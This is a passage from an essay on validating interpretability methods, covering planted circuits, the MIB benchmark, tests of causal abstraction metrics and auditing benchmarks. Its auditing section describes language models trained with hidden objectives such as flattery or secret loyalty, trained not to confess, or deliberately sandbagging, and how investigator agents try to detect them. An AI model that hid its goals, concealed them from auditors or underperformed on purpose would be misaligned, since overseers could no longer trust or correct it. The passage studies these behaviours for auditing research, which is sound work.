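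The losing methods may have failed for a reason peculiar to these networks. They also rely on gradients, which Gupta and colleagues found were very small in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks until they matched the program perfectly. The planted circuits are also open to doubt, because the output changed when Gupta and colleagues set parts outside a circuit to zero. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but the change could also come from using zero, which earlier ablation studies found to be an unreliable replacement value.

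### Scoring methods on ordinary models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, scored circuit-finding methods on both kinds of system. One of their five models has a planted circuit for the task of choosing between Mary and John, so they could check each method against the correct connections. The other four are ordinary language models with unknown circuits. There they measured how well a circuit $C$ reproduces the behaviour of the whole network $N$:

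$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit that fully reproduces the preference scores 1. To avoid depending on one choice of size, they used each method to select circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. They then plotted score against size and calculated the area between the curve and 1, which would be 0 for a perfect method.

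| Method | Planted circuit: ranks a true connection higher | GPT-2 Small: distance from 1 | Qwen-2.5: distance from 1 | Llama 3.1: distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| Integrated gradients, on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

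Exact patching, which measures the effect of each connection instead of estimating it, was narrowly the best method on GPT-2 Small but worse than random on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave it too few examples because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time can miss how they act together. Information flow routes, which keeps a connection if the sender's output resembles the receiver's input, ranked the planted connections fairly well but did worse than random on Llama.

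When the columns disagree, it is hard to say which to trust, because there is only one planted circuit. But only the planted circuit tests whether a method found the right connections. On the ordinary models, a method can score well with a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour in a different way from the model itself.

The benchmark's other half tests how well methods find a variable inside a model. Suppose a researcher thinks a model adds by carrying the one. She runs the model on 17 + 25, but replaces the supposed carry with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If she has found the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Distributed alignment search did best on this half, and the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons.

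In this half of the benchmark, the right answer comes from the researcher's proposed algorithm, which may not be the one the model uses. A patch also scores well if it changes the output as intended, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that distributed alignment search can do this using directions that play little role in the model's normal operation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported substantial improvements from nonlinear methods in a competition built on the benchmark. Those gains are hard to interpret because Sutter and colleagues proved that a powerful enough nonlinear map can match a network to any algorithm.

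### Testing the scores themselves

A benchmark's reliability depends on the scores it uses to judge explanations. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty such scores on ten systems with accepted explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a compiled transformer and the MOS 6502. For the chip, the system is a simulation of its transistors, and the explanation describes it in terms of logic gates or instructions. They also wrote broken explanations for every system and checked whether each score could tell these from the correct ones.

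Scores that compare outputs, or measure what information the two descriptions share, were unreliable. Six harder cases used broken explanations that fit ordinary observations as well as the correct one did, or failed only under particular interventions. The score *MIB* uses for most of its variable-finding tasks detected the broken explanations in two of the six cases. Only a new score, the causal abstraction error, detected them in all six. Computing it requires intervening on the parts an explanation includes and disturbing the parts it omits, to check that the omitted parts don't matter.

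Méloux and colleagues designed both the tests and the score that did best on them, so an independent trial would be more convincing. Their score also can only be used to evaluate an explanation that someone has already proposed. The correct account of the chip would score well, but the score wouldn't have led anyone to propose an adder.

They also measured how much testing it takes to expose an explanation that is only occasionally wrong. If it gives a wrong prediction for a share $p$ of interventions, it survives $n$ random ones with probability

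$$(1-p)^n$$

If an explanation is wrong 1% of the time, it takes about 300 interventions to have a 95% chance of detecting the error. In compiled transformers of increasing size, the number of interventions needed depended on how rare the error was, not on how complex the network was.

### Finding a hidden behaviour

Planted circuits exist only in tiny networks. For large language models, researchers train a behaviour into the model and ask investigators to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) concerns models that deliberately underperform.

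*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them not to confess, using either a milder or a more effective method. The investigator was an AI agent that could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end and passed if any matched the planted behaviour.

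| Extra tool | Share of investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked from outside the model. Tools that read or alter the model's internals helped somewhat on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. The investigator agent made poor use of good evidence from some tools, so a low score may be due to the agent as much as to the tool.

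The right answer in these tests is the name of a behaviour, and an investigator can often discover one such as flattery by chatting with the model. Even a perfect score on AuditBench wouldn't show that a tool can explain why a model behaved as it did, which is what the engineer wants to know, since she already knows what her assistant did.

### What a pass and a failure justify

All of these tests face the objection that the built system differs from the natural one. Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is not a processor and that people should be sceptical about generalising. They reply that brains also have modules and rhythms, so there is little reason to expect the methods they tested to give more meaningful results on brains. Gupta and colleagues concede that their networks are very small and run one algorithm each. They call the benchmark a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method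 that can't find the circuit in these networks won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models.

That argument assumes the built system is easier in every way that matters to the method. If the built system is just unlike natural ones, a method that is reliable on natural systems may fail on it too. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose half of all methods are reliable on natural systems. We can then compare what a researcher should believe after each result.

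| Test system | Reliable methods that pass | Unreliable methods that pass | Probability of reliable after a pass | Probability of reliable after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier than the natural one | 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| Unlike the natural one | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |

Failing on the easier system is strong evidence against a method. Passing is only weak evidence for it, because many bad methods also pass. On the strange system, neither result is very informative. Gupta and colleagues' networks have very small gradients, which may make their benchmark partly a strange system for methods that rely on gradients. AuditBench has the opposite problem, since the investigator found behaviours much more easily in models trained on documents. A tool that succeeds on those models may be detecting traces of the training method.

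Results from the chip support treating a passed test as only weak evidence that a method works. Granger causality identified some of the chip's links correctly, but it also reported a false link and missed a real one. It would have passed a test that included only the links it got right. Its average precision also varied on the same chip, from 0.04 to 0.25 across Wang and Kording's five test stretches of *Donkey Kong*.

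The chip lesions refute the general rule that a part must be specific to a behaviour if its loss stops only that behaviour. One counterexample is enough to refute it, however much chips differ from brains. Applying the rule to brains would require separate evidence that brains, unlike chips, have parts specialised for single behaviours. The tuning curves are a weaker case, because few engineers would have looked for brightness in that chip. Both failures count only against the methods as Jonas and Kording used them, with whole games.

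A test is therefore more informative the more closely it resembles the case being studied. The engineer could ask a colleague to train ten copies of her assistant to delete files, each for a different reason that he doesn't tell her, such as a folder named "temp" or a customer who writes in capitals. If her method attributes the deletions to haste in most of the copies, she should drop the deadline explanation unless she has other evidence for it. If it finds nine of the ten planted reasons, she can trust it somewhat more, though a planted cause may be easier to find than one that emerged on its own.
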